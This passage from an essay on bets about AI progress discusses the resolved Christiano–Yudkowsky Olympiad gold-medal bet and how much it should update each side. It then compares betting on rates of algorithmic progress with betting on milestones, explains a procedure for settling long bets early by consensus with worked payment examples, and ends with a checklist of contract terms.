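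They settled for this narrow gap because they found no clearer disagreement that would resolve in time. Christiano was willing to put more than 25% on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could have won that bet only once the world seemed too close to ending for four such years to occur. Christiano would also have preferred a question on which he was near 50% and Yudkowsky held the more unusual view. Instead, Christiano had the extreme position, and he suspected that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky.

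In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal result. The bet's terms required a system that was built before the contest and could win within the contest's time limits, and one commenter thought the announcement did not yet meet that standard. A prediction market on the question rose to 93% and later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. This prediction fared better, since the models that reached gold in 2025 all failed on that year's hardest problem. A former medallist who had served on a contest jury had warned that Christiano's probabilities for gold and for the hardest problem were too close together. He argued that in a year with a favourable mix of problems, specialised solvers might collect enough points for gold without coming close to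 solving the hardest one. Christiano had said in advance that gold without the hardest problem would change his mind in the same direction as a solution to that problem, but by less.

The forecasters' probabilities determine how strongly the result favours one over the other. Yudkowsky gave the outcome 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so it favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If there had been no gold by 2025, the result would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, he would need about 67 independent questions like this one to expect a ratio of 10 to 1 in his favour.

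Even a ratio of 2 to 1 is too large to apply to their wider dispute. Neither had studied the question closely, and Christiano agreed with a critic that it would be reasonable to update very little. Someone who shared Christiano's view of the economy could also have bet on a gold medal because they had followed progress in mathematical AI more closely. A gold medal in 2025 is compatible with both a gradual and an abrupt takeoff.

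### Betting on a rate or on a milestone

The date of a milestone depends on algorithmic progress, but also on spending and everything else that makes models better. Suppose one person expects algorithms to improve 10× a year while training budgets stay flat, and another expects 3× a year with budgets growing 4×. They expect effective compute to grow 10× and 12× a year, so they would predict nearly the same milestones at nearly the same dates, and a bet on Olympiad medals would be unlikely to show who was right about algorithms. The $1 billion training run, one of the milestones on Barnett and Besiroglu's list, could even have happened without any algorithmic progress.

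A bet on the rate would separate a forecast of 3× a year from one of 10×, but it depends on estimates of training compute, which can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. After one year the forecasts differ by a factor of only 3.3, so a single bad estimate could decide the result. After three years they are 27× and 1,000×, so an error of that size no longer matters much. A rate bet should therefore run for at least two or three years or combine several independent measurements.

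Bets on the rate of progress also work better for catch-up than for the frontier, because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. In a dispute about the frontier, the bettors may only be able to observe whether a milestone has been reached. In that case, they should also forecast training budgets separately.

Because a rate is a number, the payment can depend on how far the result lies from an agreed line. For a dispute between 3× and 10×, the line halfway on a log scale is about 5.5× a year. The bettors could agree on $1,000 for each order of magnitude above or below it, up to some maximum. A result of 10× would then earn the person who expected fast progress

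$1,000 × log10(10 / 5.5) ≈ $260

and a result of 3× would cost them about the same. A result close to the line would move very little money, which gives both sides less reason to fight over a small correction to a compute estimate.

### Settling early by consensus

Besiroglu has proposed a way to settle long bets before the outcome is known:

1. Two people bet on a long-term question and agree to review the bet after a fixed period, such as five years.
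2. At the review, each gives their current probability to an intermediary, who announces both at the same moment.
3. If both want to stop, they settle according to how far the average of the two probabilities has moved from the original price.
4. Each must also accept further bets at the odds they have just reported, and these bets have to be fairly large.
5. If they don't settle, they repeat the review after another period.

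Suppose two people stake $500 each at even odds. At the review, the one who bet on yes reports 80% and the other reports 60%. The average is 70%. One natural way to calculate the payment is to value the original bet at that probability:

0.7 × $500 − 0.3 × $500 = $200

So the person who bet on no pays $200 and the bet ends.

The compulsory further bets discourage lying. If the person who bet on "no" reported 20% instead of 60%, the average would be 50% and they would owe nothing. But the opponent could then demand another bet at 20%, staking $100 against $400. The liar, who really believes 60%, would expect to lose $200 on that bet on average (0.6 × $400 − 0.4 × $100), which cancels the saving. The further bets must therefore be larger than this one for lying to lose more money than it saves. The method can still fail if the liar has hedged by making the opposite bet with somebody else.

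Barnett and Besiroglu included this procedure as an option in their 2022 offer, with a review every two years. The bet ended more simply, when each of them separately conceded and paid. One of the winners accepted the money but wanted to be able to return it if the world turned out differently.

Bettors who already agree on who was closer can settle early, which frees their money and attention. But they may pay the wrong person if both have overreacted to an impressive new model. Those who care about their track record should still note the actual outcome on the original date.

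### A checklist for the terms

The GDP bet is a good model for the general clauses. It names the exact data series and measures growth from the previous peak, so that a recovery from a recession can't trigger a payout. If the first figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the official third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. A bet on algorithmic progress needs similar clauses, plus some of its own:

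- **Baseline:** Name the starting model, its score, its training compute and the start date. Use the cheapest model that reaches the score on the day of the agreement. With an older one, part of the progress has already happened, as in Johnson's offer, which started three years after Chinchilla.
- **Index version:** Name the version, say whether scores are rounded, and save a copy of the starting data.
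- **Compute source:** Name the database, the lowest confidence label that counts and the date on which to read the figures. Say whether post-training is included.
- **Distilled models:** Decide whether they count. If they don't, say what evidence is enough to exclude a model whose developer discloses nothing, because suspicion alone will start an argument.
- **Arbiter:** Choose one now, with a substitute. The GDP bet leaves the choice until a dispute arises, when the two sides are least likely to agree. Barnett and Besiroglu would have asked the first author of a robot paper whether the robot met their conditions, although that person would have had an interest in saying yes.
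- **Fallback:** Say what replaces the index or database if its publisher stops updating it. Say also whether a deliberate slowdown by the major laboratories cancels the bet, and define one. A person who wanted to take the 2030 bet asked for such a clause, but wasn't sure whether OpenAI's months of testing before it released GPT-4 would count.
- **Payment:** List the parties, the stakes and the deadline, and say what counts as accepting. Specify any adjustment for inflation and whether the bettors can settle early.
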